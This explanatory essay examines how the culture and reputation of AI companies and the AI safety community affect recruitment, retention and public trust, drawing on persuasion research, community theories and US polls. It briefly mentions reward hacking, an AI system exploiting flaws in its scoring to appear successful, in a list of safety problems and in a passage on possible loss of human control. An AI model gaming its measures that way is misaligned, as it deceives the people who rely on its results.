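# How the Social Culture of AI Affects Who Joins the Field and Who Is Believed

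## What is being asked, and who the two communities are

The social culture of artificial intelligence (AI) means the habits, values, manners and ways of living and working that people in the field share, as distinct from their technical claims. Politicians, journalists and many people in the field believe that the manners and reputation of AI people attract some recruits and put off others, affect whether respected researchers stay involved, and influence whether the public accepts the technology and believes those who call it dangerous.

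People make the claim about two groups. One is the companies that build AI. Political Wire's *AI Leaders Become a Political Liability* (2026) quotes the news site Axios as saying that Washington "has always viewed Silicon Valley as culturally strange" and that the current AI leaders are becoming a liability. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, told Axios that it is hard to find an industry more cut off from the lives of ordinary Americans, according to NDTV's *AI कंपनियों से अमेरिका परेशान, व्हाइट हाउस ने भेजा 'साइलेंट मैसेज'*, a Hindi account of the same report.

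The other group is the researchers and campaigners who warn about AI, and the complaint about them often comes from their own members. *EA can sound less weird if we want it to* is a post on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to seek the most effective ways of doing good. Its author argues that people take an opinion less seriously when it sounds weird, however good the evidence for it. Curtis's remark shows what one senator thinks, and the forum post relies on a general psychological bias, so neither establishes whether either group has lost recruits, colleagues or votes because of its manners.

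### Four links in the claim

The claim links four things: how the group lives and works, how that life is portrayed, what outsiders believe about the group, and what they then do, such as apply for a job, leave one, trust a warning or vote for a candidate.

Each link needs its own evidence. Interviews and observation can establish how people in a Berkeley research office live, but not what a voter in Ohio has heard about them. A study of films or news stories shows how these people are portrayed, but not whether audiences absorbed the portrayal. Polls record beliefs but seldom where they came from. Application figures, resignations and election results record what people did, but people usually act for several reasons. An experiment can isolate one cause, for instance by having different speakers give the same warning, but it normally measures reactions minutes later rather than careers or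 votes.

The chain can also break or run in reverse. A graduate may find AI executives unpleasant and still take an AI job for the salary. A worker who loses a job to software may turn against the company first and only later decide that its founders are strange. A false stereotype can also deter people, so showing that a portrayal is unfair would not show that it is harmless.

Mint's *The American rebellion against AI is gaining steam* reports that in May 2026, students at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, when he spoke about AI at their graduation. We can't tell from the booing alone whether they objected to Schmidt, to people like him, or to their chances of finding work, though it could easily be taken as evidence of any of these.

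### The AI industry

The AI industry consists of the companies that build and sell AI systems, along with their executives, staff and investors. The best-known companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable ("frontier") models. The term also includes the chip maker Nvidia, venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen, and small firms that sell a single AI product.

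Outsiders hear far more from a few chief executives than from their employees, partly because the companies control what staff publish. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, developers such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what staff published around 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. That is one anonymous recollection, but if it is typical, the industry's public image reflects how its leaders behave much more than daily life in its laboratories.

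Some of those leaders, executives at several frontier companies, told reporters that the negative opinions surprised them, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). Tech Brew's *AI has a PR problem* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia found the public's perception of AI "extremely hurtful". Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said at Davos that AI risks losing its "social permission" to operate unless people feel that it improves their lives. Better manners would not address Nadella's concern, because it is about what the product does for people.

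### The AI safety community

The AI safety community is the network of researchers, funders, training programmes and forums that formed around preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Its central concern is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Much of its technical work goes into alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values.

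Scholars who study the network call it an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared commitments and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a hostile account, describes it as a dynamic yet insular community that grew up mainly outside universities. In research presented at Princeton's technology-policy centre (CITP), Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues emphasise how widely its members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Some insiders reject the idea of a single group. *Branding AI Safety Groups*, a guide for local organisers, calls AI safety "a field, not a cohesive community". Findings about one circle, such as the rationalists of Berkeley, therefore may not hold for a doctoral student in another country who works on the same technical problem.

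AI ethics is a separate field from AI safety. Its researchers concentrate on harms that AI systems already cause, and some of them are among the AI safety community's sharpest critics. A risk advocate is anyone who publicly argues that advanced AI could cause catastrophe. Many risk advocates belong to the AI safety community, but Geoffrey Hinton, the most famous of them, became known for his work in mainstream neural-network research.

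### How the AI safety community grew

The community began outside academic computer science. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit now in Berkeley. Transformer reports that many of today's prominent researchers credit their decision to join the field to Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk and his very long Harry Potter fan fiction about rational thinking. Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, the online forum where the rationalist community gathered and much early writing on AI risk appeared. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known illustration of that risk, an AI that pursues the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips at the expense of everything else.

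Effective altruism supplied a moral case and, in time, most of the money. Its early members focused on causes such as malaria nets and deworming. Some of them came to see existential risk as a long-term moral priority and put AI near the top of their list when few other donors were interested.

Mainstream computer science took up the subject between 2015 and 2017. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), a survey of campaigns by AI researchers, treats a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 as the landmark. That month, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter calling for research on how to avoid AI's pitfalls. In 2016 Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The Asilomar conference of January 2017 produced principles that several thousand AI researchers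 signed.

A change of vocabulary accompanied these meetings. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic, with turning the philosophers' worries into a technical agenda. The paper named five problems:

- negative side effects, the damage that a system does on the way to its goal;
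- reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success;
- scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when checking all its work costs too much;
- safe exploration, or how a system can try new actions without disaster;
- robustness to distributional shift, meaning good behaviour in conditions unlike those of training.

A researcher could work on any of the five without having a view on human extinction or having read LessWrong. That may be part of why the agenda spread, but AI systems were also improving quickly in the same years, and the timing alone is not enough to separate the two causes.

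Academics were slower to accept the AI safety community than to come into contact with it. By 2021 the large AI conferences NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI regularly held safety workshops, but the field still had no independent conference, according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021). David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the whole community as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". Both remarks are recollections of colleagues' opinions. They are evidence about who was believed, but not about how many academics stayed away as a result.

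According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the research agenda has since broadened to include governance and the safety of whole systems, partly in response to critics who accused the field of ideological sameness. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once identified as effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety, because they want broader political alliances than a niche ideology would allow. If that reading is right, people inside the community already act as though its reputation hurts them.

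### Where the two groups overlap

People move between the groups. Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, and its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies.

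Money connects the two communities less directly. AI companies employ many safety researchers. Most safety organisations outside the companies depend on donors with ties to effective altruism, above all Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has given more than $205 million to groups concerned with transformative AI since January 2024. The figure comes from Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

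The two communities overlap most visibly in where they are based. *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* (2022) told newcomers that most senior members of the movement in Berkeley worked on AI safety, while OpenAI and Anthropic had offices in San Francisco, 13 miles away. People on both sides have worked to bring the groups closer. Constellation, a Berkeley research centre, held a day-long workshop in November 2025 at which safety researchers spoke to industry professionals. Manifold's funding application, *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF* (2025), proposed to seat effective altruists, safety researchers and start-up founders together near the big companies. London is the other centre, with the headquarters of Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's *Announcing our San Francisco office* said the institute would open a branch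 in California to hire talent and work with its American counterpart.

Outsiders can easily mistake the two groups for one. Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's choice for AI czar, regarded Anthropic as part of a wider network of "AI doomers", whose members he called "committed leftists". Anthropic has deep roots in the AI safety community and is also one of the industry's largest firms, so a person who dislikes it might be reacting to either fact. Researchers cannot distinguish these reactions with polls and experiments that refer only to "AI people".

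### The extinction statement of May 2023

The two groups appeared together most visibly on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months earlier, Musk and others had called for a pause in AI development in a longer letter. The May statement contained no policy proposal, so people who disagreed about remedies could sign it more easily.

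The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the people who signed the statement. They include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Russell and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, along with professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons. No leader of Meta signed. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

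The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* had a social purpose as well as a factual one. Its preamble says that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the list of names should make it common knowledge how many experts share the concern. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers told fellow effective altruists that they hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that respectable people can discuss in public. They were betting on source credibility, the expertise and trustworthiness that an audience sees in a speaker. People who found an idea eccentric when they read it on a forum might take it seriously if it came from Hinton.

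The same list that lent the warning authority through its professors also gave sceptics a reason to doubt it, because it included executives who sold the technology. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), published that day, also raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy. It is hard to tell from the event itself how much either group of names influenced the public. The press release cited a recent poll in which most Americans already believed that AI threatened humanity's future, so at least part of that concern came before the statement.

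### Other reasons to dislike AI

Hostility to AI has many possible causes besides the culture of AI people, so any evidence for a cultural effect has to hold up against those other explanations.

Many accounts of why people oppose AI put jobs first. Amodei said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He now says he overstated the damage, but The New Republic's *The Data Center Backlash Is a Rare Bright Spot in American Politics* still ranks job losses as AI's biggest harm. Someone who believed the forecast would have reason to oppose AI even if they liked the people building it.

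Data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, have caused local opposition over land, water, noise and power. Residents often blame them for higher energy bills, but Garimella (2026), in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, finds that through 2024 they did not raise electricity bills and in some places lowered them. That evidence stops before much of the recent construction, and a mistaken belief about bills can still make people angry. Garimella also points out that opposition is about as high among people who live far from any data centre, which suggests that local nuisance is not the only cause.

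Parents worry that AI will undermine their children's education and mental health. Others distrust large companies in general. Amodei, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), said that Americans "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over". He was describing a suspicion of Big Tech that predates the current AI companies.

Commentators disagree about how much of the public's anger at AI can be explained by the culture of AI people. Big Technology's *AI's Public Relations Emergency* argues that the industry would have a serious problem even with perfect communication, though its leaders' messages have made things worse. Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* finds it impossible to separate AI's poor image from its leaders' rhetoric, including their talk of human extinction. The journalist Jasmine Sun, quoted in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering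 That the Public Hates It*, defines AI populism as a view of AI as something that "out-of-touch billionaires" push onto an unwilling public. Her definition makes the builders part of the grievance, but it also includes their wealth, which people can resent without disliking how AI people live.

These explanations predict different patterns. If jobs drive the hostility, it should be strongest among people whose work AI threatens. General distrust of large companies should lower other technology firms' ratings by about as much. Worry about children should show up most among parents. A cultural effect would have to remain after accounting for all of these. The clearest evidence would be people judging the same message or job differently when told who was behind it. Huang offers another explanation, blaming "doomers" for the backlash against AI. If he is right, the industry is unpopular partly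 because the public believed risk advocates.

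## Theories of how a group's image affects who joins and who is believed

Long before anyone argued about AI, psychologists compared how people judge the same message from different speakers. Most claims that a group with an unpopular image loses its audience go back to that work. An economist and, later, members of the AI safety community added ideas about who leaves a group and how those who stay change.

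### Source credibility

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four short articles on current issues. One article discussed whether a practical atomic-powered submarine could be built yet. Some students read it under the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy. Others read the same text under the name of the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% trusted. The students had given their opinions five days earlier in what they thought was a general survey, so Hovland and Weiss could see who changed their minds.

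Trusted sources moved a net 23.0% of opinions towards the article's position, and distrusted sources moved 6.6%. Yet the students learned the facts about equally well from both, with 84% and 81.5% of quiz answers correct. Distrust also affected how they judged the reasoning. Among students who already agreed with an article, 72% thought the facts justified its conclusion when it was attributed to a trusted source, compared with 51% when it was attributed to a distrusted one.

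Four weeks later the gap had closed, with net changes of roughly 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss explained this "sleeper effect" by proposing that people stop connecting a claim with its source before they forget the claim, and so lose their reason for rejecting it.

The main analysis covered only 61 students, who had to read whatever the researchers gave them. On one topic, the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. The experiment also had no neutral source, so we can't tell from it whether a good name helps or a bad one hurts.

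If the theory holds for AI, people who distrust AI executives will understand their warnings and promises but not accept them. Some of this resistance might fade over a few weeks. But Hovland and Weiss expected no such sleeper effect when people associate a speaker and a position so closely that one brings the other to mind. Someone who thinks of Yudkowsky whenever they think of human extinction may keep discounting the idea for as long as they distrust him.

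Later psychologists studied when the speaker matters most. In a 1981 experiment by Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and a colleague, students heard a proposal for a new compulsory exam. Students it would not affect relied mainly on the speaker's expertise, while those who would have to take it paid more attention to the quality of the arguments. By analogy, the speaker should matter most to people who think AI won't affect them for decades.

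### Warmth and competence

A group can seem expert without seeming trustworthy, or the reverse. The psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues based the stereotype content model, a general theory of stereotypes, on a similar distinction. People judge a group's warmth, meaning whether it intends them well, and its competence, meaning whether it can act on its intentions. High-status groups look competent, while groups that compete with us for jobs or resources look cold. People therefore respect successful competitors without liking them, and AI companies that promise to automate their customers' work fit this description closely.

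Earlier research found that people see scientists as competent but cold. Rutjens, Niehoff and Heine (2022), in *The (im-)moral scientist?*, suspected that "warmth" combined two different traits, morality (being honest, sincere and trustworthy) and sociability (being likeable, warm and friendly). They asked 140 Amsterdam students to rate fictional characters on seven-point scales. The students rated the typical scientist higher for competence (5.8) and morality (5.1) than for sociability (4.5). They rated a religious person 4.3 for competence and 5.0 for sociability.

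Other measures of morality are less favorable to scientists. In ten earlier studies, Rutjens and Heine found that people thought scientists likely to violate norms of loyalty, authority and especially purity, though not of care or fairness. Participants also believed that scientists put knowledge ahead of morality and might be dangerous. A poll could therefore find that the public trusts scientists or fears them, depending on which virtues it measures.

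The employer made more difference than the profession. Half the students rated a university scientist and half rated one in the pharmaceutical industry. The two scientists got similar ratings for competence (6.2 and 5.9), but students rated the university scientist as much more moral (5.7 against 4.1). If the same holds in AI, a researcher who moves from a university to a company will seem about as competent but noticeably less moral, even if they repeat the same opinions. Members of the AI safety community are harder to place, because an audience may see them as scientists, company employees or campaigners. The ratings came from students judging invented people, so they are weak evidence of how a voter judges a particular executive. They also don't show whether a cold image puts off applicants, which psychologists usually study by measuring the sense of belonging.

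### Weirdness points

Members of effective altruism have their own theory of credibility, which they use mainly to advise each other. Wildeford (2014, writing as Peter Hurford), in *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely*, proposed that listeners stop taking any of a speaker's odd opinions seriously once the speaker has voiced too many. According to the theory, people are biased against ideas that sound weird, trust an idea even less when few others believe it, and let one odd trait colour their view of everything else about a person.

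On this theory, someone who urges friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegan, sign up to have their bodies frozen after death and support open borders will persuade them of less than someone who argues for only one of the four. Wildeford also recommended dressing conventionally and arguing for more ordinary policies when they are almost as good. He suggested that EA might leave AI risk to MIRI and say little about it on 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers site. The movement instead took up AI risk itself and discussed it prominently on the site.

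Wildeford later learned that social psychologists already called the idea "idiosyncrasy credits". A person earns a group's tolerance by meeting its expectations and uses it up by departing from them, which helps explain why groups tolerate more from some people than from others. A reader of the post suggested that the academic prestige of Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees had made Yudkowsky's arguments more appealing. Nine years later, the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement sought the same benefit from Hinton and Bengio.

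The weakest part of the theory is the claim in its title that a person has a set amount of "weirdness points", because the amount does not seem to be fixed. Other readers objected that some audiences reward odd opinions, because a person who hears one surprising truth from a speaker may listen harder for the next. Radicals can also make moderates look reasonable, as vegans do for vegetarians. One critic complained that people use "weird" for three different judgements, that a speaker is unserious, untrustworthy or unrealistic. Wearing a suit might make a speaker seem more serious, but not more trustworthy or realistic. Wildeford replied that this analysis was more valuable than his own.

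He had warned from the start that his evidence was not strong, and in 2022 he wrote that he was unsure whether the post had done more good than harm. By then he thought EA had enough credibility to stay weird, since its odder interests had drawn attention to neglected subjects such as AI risk. Another reader, who was already anxious about being disliked when they joined EA, came to feel that every strange habit damaged the movement and made the world worse. The theory does not consider that advice meant to make a community more persuasive can make some members wonder whether they should be in it.

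### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gives the standard account of what dissatisfied members do. When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty (attachment to the organisation) keeps them from leaving at once and gives them a reason to complain first. The threat of leaving makes their complaints harder to ignore.

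Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality often leave first, and that these same people would have complained most effectively. When a state school declines, for example, the parents who care most about education may move their children to private schools, and the school can then keep declining with little protest.

The same could happen at an AI company if its most safety-minded researchers dislike the way it behaves and can easily find work elsewhere. If they resign one by one, fewer people are left to object, and the colleagues who share their worries become a smaller minority. But a resignation that reaches the newspapers is also a complaint, and it may put more pressure on the company than years of internal memos. Hirschman also saw that people can leave an organisation and still be affected by it. A researcher who believes that a company may build something catastrophic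 has a reason to stay and argue, because quitting would not protect them from it.

Leaving the AI safety community is much easier than leaving a job. A researcher who finds its habits off-putting can keep working on the same research problem and stop using the label or going to the parties. The former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety have done something like this. Because people can leave so easily and quietly, leaders may hear few complaints about a culture that many people dislike. The theory doesn't predict how many would leave, or whether they would leave over manners rather than pay or research direction.

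### Evaporative cooling

In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007) uses an analogy from physics to describe how departures affect the opinions of the people who remain. Physicists can cool a cloud of trapped atoms by letting the fastest ones escape. Each takes more than its share of energy with it, so the average energy of the rest falls.

The "fast atoms" in a group are its sceptical members, who are the first to lose patience and leave when a prophecy fails or a scandal breaks. The average opinion then becomes more extreme even if nobody has changed their mind. For example, if five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, their average is 50%. If the two least worried leave, the average rises to 70%. The remaining three also now argue only with each other, and the person at 50%, who used to be in the middle, is now the most sceptical.

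*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* uses the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand as an example. When her affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden became known, many of them followed Branden into a looser movement, while her most devoted admirers stayed with her. In another example, a few members of a mailing list insulted its libertarians until most of them quit, and the list then shifted to the political left. Yudkowsky did not measure opinions in either case.

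Later evidence has undermined his most famous example, which came from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by three psychologists about a small group in the Chicago area who expected a flood and a rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, the believers became keener to win converts after the saucers failed to arrive. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed archives to show that the group had sought converts well before the failure, that its leader recanted, and that it soon dissolved. Kelly argues that scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive a failed prophecy, because surviving groups are easier to find than those that dissolved.

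If groups rarely come back stronger from a shock, there is less for Yudkowsky's mechanism to explain. Average conviction still rises wherever the sceptics leave first, but whether they do has to be checked in each case, because the most committed members may feel the most betrayed and leave before anyone else. To test the idea on the AI safety community, a researcher would have to compare the risk estimates of people who left with those of people who stayed, and find out whether those who stayed had changed their views.

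A community can also become more extreme without anyone leaving, if its reputation for strangeness keeps moderate people from applying. Members of EA have worried about this process in their own movement. The title of a December 2022 post on the EA forum described EA as "probably undergoing" evaporative cooling. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, had collapsed a month earlier.

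Yudkowsky recommends tolerating dissenters for longer than seems justified, because once a group expels its oddest member, someone else becomes the oddest. He also acknowledges a counterpoint from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, that a science may make real progress only after its members stop explaining themselves to outsiders and rely on a shared technical language. A narrow community might therefore do better research while giving outsiders less reason to believe it.

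### When a listener may discount the speaker

Rejecting a claim merely because of its source is a mistake logicians call the genetic fallacy. Bostrom's paperclip argument is no better or worse when a disagreeable person repeats it. But most people who hear that AI might cause human extinction can't work through the arguments, so they have to decide whether to trust the speaker, and facts about the speaker are then part of the evidence.

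Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a man who sits in a parked car with his eyes shut while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing vehicle. He has some reason to believe the voice, but loses it when he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. He commits no fallacy in doubting the speaker, because the blindfold bears directly on whether the speaker could know.

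Goldman, a philosopher, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives, including replies to the other;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- the judgement of people qualified to assess experts, which includes degrees and other credentials;
- each expert's interests and biases;
- each expert's track record.

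Goldman's list doesn't include diet, dress or living arrangements, though he doesn't claim that it is complete. Living in a group house in Berkeley is not, by itself, a reason to dismiss an author's warning. It would matter if it showed, for example, that the author's friends, landlord and employer all shared one opinion and that the author would lose a lot by abandoning it, because that would be evidence of bias, which is on the list.

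Some of the remaining tests are easier to apply to AI than others. Credentials favour the risk advocates in one respect, since Hinton and Bengio have as much standing as anybody in the field. People on several sides have interests at stake. The executives who signed the extinction statement sell the technology, safety researchers depend on donors who take the danger seriously, and many sceptics work for companies that would like fewer rules. Nobody has a track record in predicting human extinction, but both sides have made dated forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do, and a patient outsider can check those.

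Arguments are the hardest kind of evidence for a novice to use. Goldman divides an expert's statements into exoteric ones, which a novice can check, and esoteric ones, which only specialists can. Even when most of the premises are esoteric, a novice may learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman treats this as a rough sign and warns that a quick, fluent manner is less reliable, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too. By the same reasoning, an awkward manner is poor evidence of ignorance.

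He is also cautious about judging a claim by how many people believe it. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word, however many of them there are. The reasonable version of the complaint that AI safety is a cult is that its members defer in this way. Whether that is true depends on whether they would have reached a different conclusion if the evidence had been different.

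### A worked example

An example with probabilities shows how much that question matters. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology carries a serious risk. She believes there is a 90% chance that risk advocates would warn about it if the risk were real, and a 30% chance if it were not. They then issue a warning.

Among 1,000 technologies like this one, the risk would be real in 100, and the advocates would warn about 90 of those. They would also warn about 270 of the 900 where the risk is not real. Of these 360 warnings, 90 would be right, so the listener should now put the probability that the risk is real at 90/360, or 25%.

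Now suppose she concludes that the group admits only people who already believe in the danger. It would still warn about a real risk with probability 0.9, but it would also warn about a false one with probability 0.8. The group would still give 90 correct warnings, but it would now give 720 false alarms, so her belief should rise only to 90/810, or about 11%.

| What the listener believes about the speakers | Chance of a warning if the risk is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Belief after the warning |
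|---|---|---|---|
| They sometimes raise false alarms | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| They admit only believers | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 11% |
| They would warn whatever the facts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| A cautious outsider who seldom warns | 0.5 | 0.1 | about 36% |

The numbers are invented, but in general the strength of a warning as evidence depends on how much more likely it is when the danger is real than when it isn't. A single warning from a cautious outsider can therefore be stronger evidence than one from a committed group, even if the outsider would miss half of all real dangers. More speakers add evidence only when they are independent. A second advocate of the first kind would raise the listener's belief from 25% to 50% if they had made up their mind separately, but would leave it at 25% if they had copied the first advocate.

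The discount also has a limit. If a group would warn whatever the facts, its warning gives the listener no information, so her estimate should stay at 10%. She would have reason to go lower only if she thought the group was more likely to warn about false dangers than real ones. Someone who becomes less worried after hearing an irritating advocate has usually discounted the warning more than the evidence justifies.

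The conclusion depends on the figure of 0.8, so the listener needs a reason for choosing it. Agreement within a group isn't reason enough. Practically every astronomer believes that the Earth goes round the Sun, and people still trust them on this because astronomers would have noticed if the evidence had pointed the other way. If people join the AI safety community after examining the arguments, and would have stayed out had the arguments been bad, then 0.8 is too high. If they join through friends and absorb the belief afterwards, it may be about right. The theories of exit and evaporative cooling matter here because they describe how a group could lose the members who would have said that a particular alarm was false.

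None of this applies when a listener can confirm an argument's premises and see that the conclusion follows, because then it doesn't matter how likely the speaker was to offer it. Goldman calls this direct justification, and he thinks novices seldom get it from experts, partly because novices don't know how the other side would reply. A community of believers will also have collected arguments for its view more diligently than arguments against it, so even a listener who has checked every step should ask which counterarguments she hasn't heard.

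Many arguments about AI can be checked only in part. Anyone can watch a recording of a program cheating its scoring system (reward hacking), and they need to trust only that the recording is genuine. Whether such cheating will lead to a permanent loss of human control depends on how much more capable future systems will be and whether engineers will have fixed the problem by then. Most listeners can't judge that for themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe.

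## Polls on AI companies, their leaders and their scientists

Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI but far fewer about the people who make it. Most answers about those people are unfavourable. The reasons are much less clear, because few pollsters who ask about trust also ask why people answered as they did.

### How people rate AI scientists

The most detailed study, *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), compared how American adults see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. It used a national probability panel, whose members a polling firm recruits at random. In November 2023, 1,538 people answered questions about climate scientists. Surveys of 1,555 people in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025 covered AI scientists and scientists in general.

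Respondents rated 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements form five scales:

- credibility, or whether the scientists are competent and trustworthy and share the respondent's values;
- prudence, or whether they avoid unintended consequences, cutting corners and feeling superior to others;
- unbiasedness, or whether they keep their own biases out of their work;
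- self-correction, or whether they catch mistakes, take responsibility for them and prevent fraud;
- benefit, or whether their work helps the country and the respondent.

AI scientists had the worst overall score in both years. Scientists in general and climate scientists did not differ significantly from each other. Some of the average scores are below. Higher scores are always more favourable.

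| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Walter and colleagues trace the difference to "unintended consequences", where AI scientists got their lowest score, but their figures suggest a broader problem. AI scientists trailed scientists in general by 0.52 points on both unintended consequences and shared values, 0.54 on personal benefit and 0.59 on trustworthiness, but by only 0.26 on competence. This is roughly what the theory of warmth and competence predicts, since people think AI scientists are nearly as able as other scientists but doubt their intentions.

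"Share my values" was the closest any of these polls came to a question about culture, and AI scientists did badly on it. But respondents could have been thinking of religion, politics or money. They could also have judged the scientists by the technology, reasoning that people who would automate their job can't share their values. The phrase "AI scientist" also doesn't make clear who employs the person. If Americans picture AI scientists as company staff, they may have been reacting in the same way as the Amsterdam students who rated an industry scientist as less moral than a university one.

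Political views made little difference to ratings of AI scientists. Liberals rated all three groups more favourably than conservatives did, but the gap was 1.32 points for climate scientists, 0.85 for scientists in general and 0.28 for AI scientists in 2025. Ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists, 17% for scientists in general and 2% for AI scientists.

News habits and ideology together explained 49% of the variation in views of climate scientists and 7% for AI scientists in 2025. So it is unlikely that one set of outlets had taught its audience to dislike AI scientists while another defended them. All the outlets may still have given people much the same unflattering picture, because comparing audiences would not reveal that.

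Ratings of AI scientists didn't improve between 2024 and 2025, although more Americans had started using AI. Walter and colleagues conclude that the negativity is more than a passing panic about something new, though one year is a short time to test that. In 2025, the belief that AI research brings benefits predicted support for federal funding of it about twice as strongly as the scientists' credibility did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people care more about what they will get from the research than about who does it.

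Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found the same worry about side effects in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. Of those surveyed, 69.5% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% expected valuable ones. Republicans, Democrats and independents were almost equally likely to see AI as risky for society. People can expect an invention to go wrong and still think the researcher behind it is honest, careful and likeable.

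### Confidence in the companies

Polls about companies use looser wording, and several don't single out AI companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a series with Bentley University, reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The question is about businesses in general, so a respondent could have been thinking of a bank's chatbot or an employer's hiring software.

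The same difficulty affects Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March 2026, and 76% said that businesses weren't doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, largely unchanged from April 2025. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. People had become more worried about AI without becoming noticeably more suspicious of the businesses, though their opinion on transparency didn't have much room to get worse.

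In February 2026, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked how much confidence people had in "U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly" (*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). According to The Next Web (2026), 59% had little or none, but 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. Despite this distrust, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49%, according to Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

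To show how unpopular the AI industry is, journalists often quote a figure about AI itself. Angelo (2026), in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*, describes an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted from 27 February to 3 March 2026. It found that 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. Only the Democratic Party and Iran had worse net ratings.

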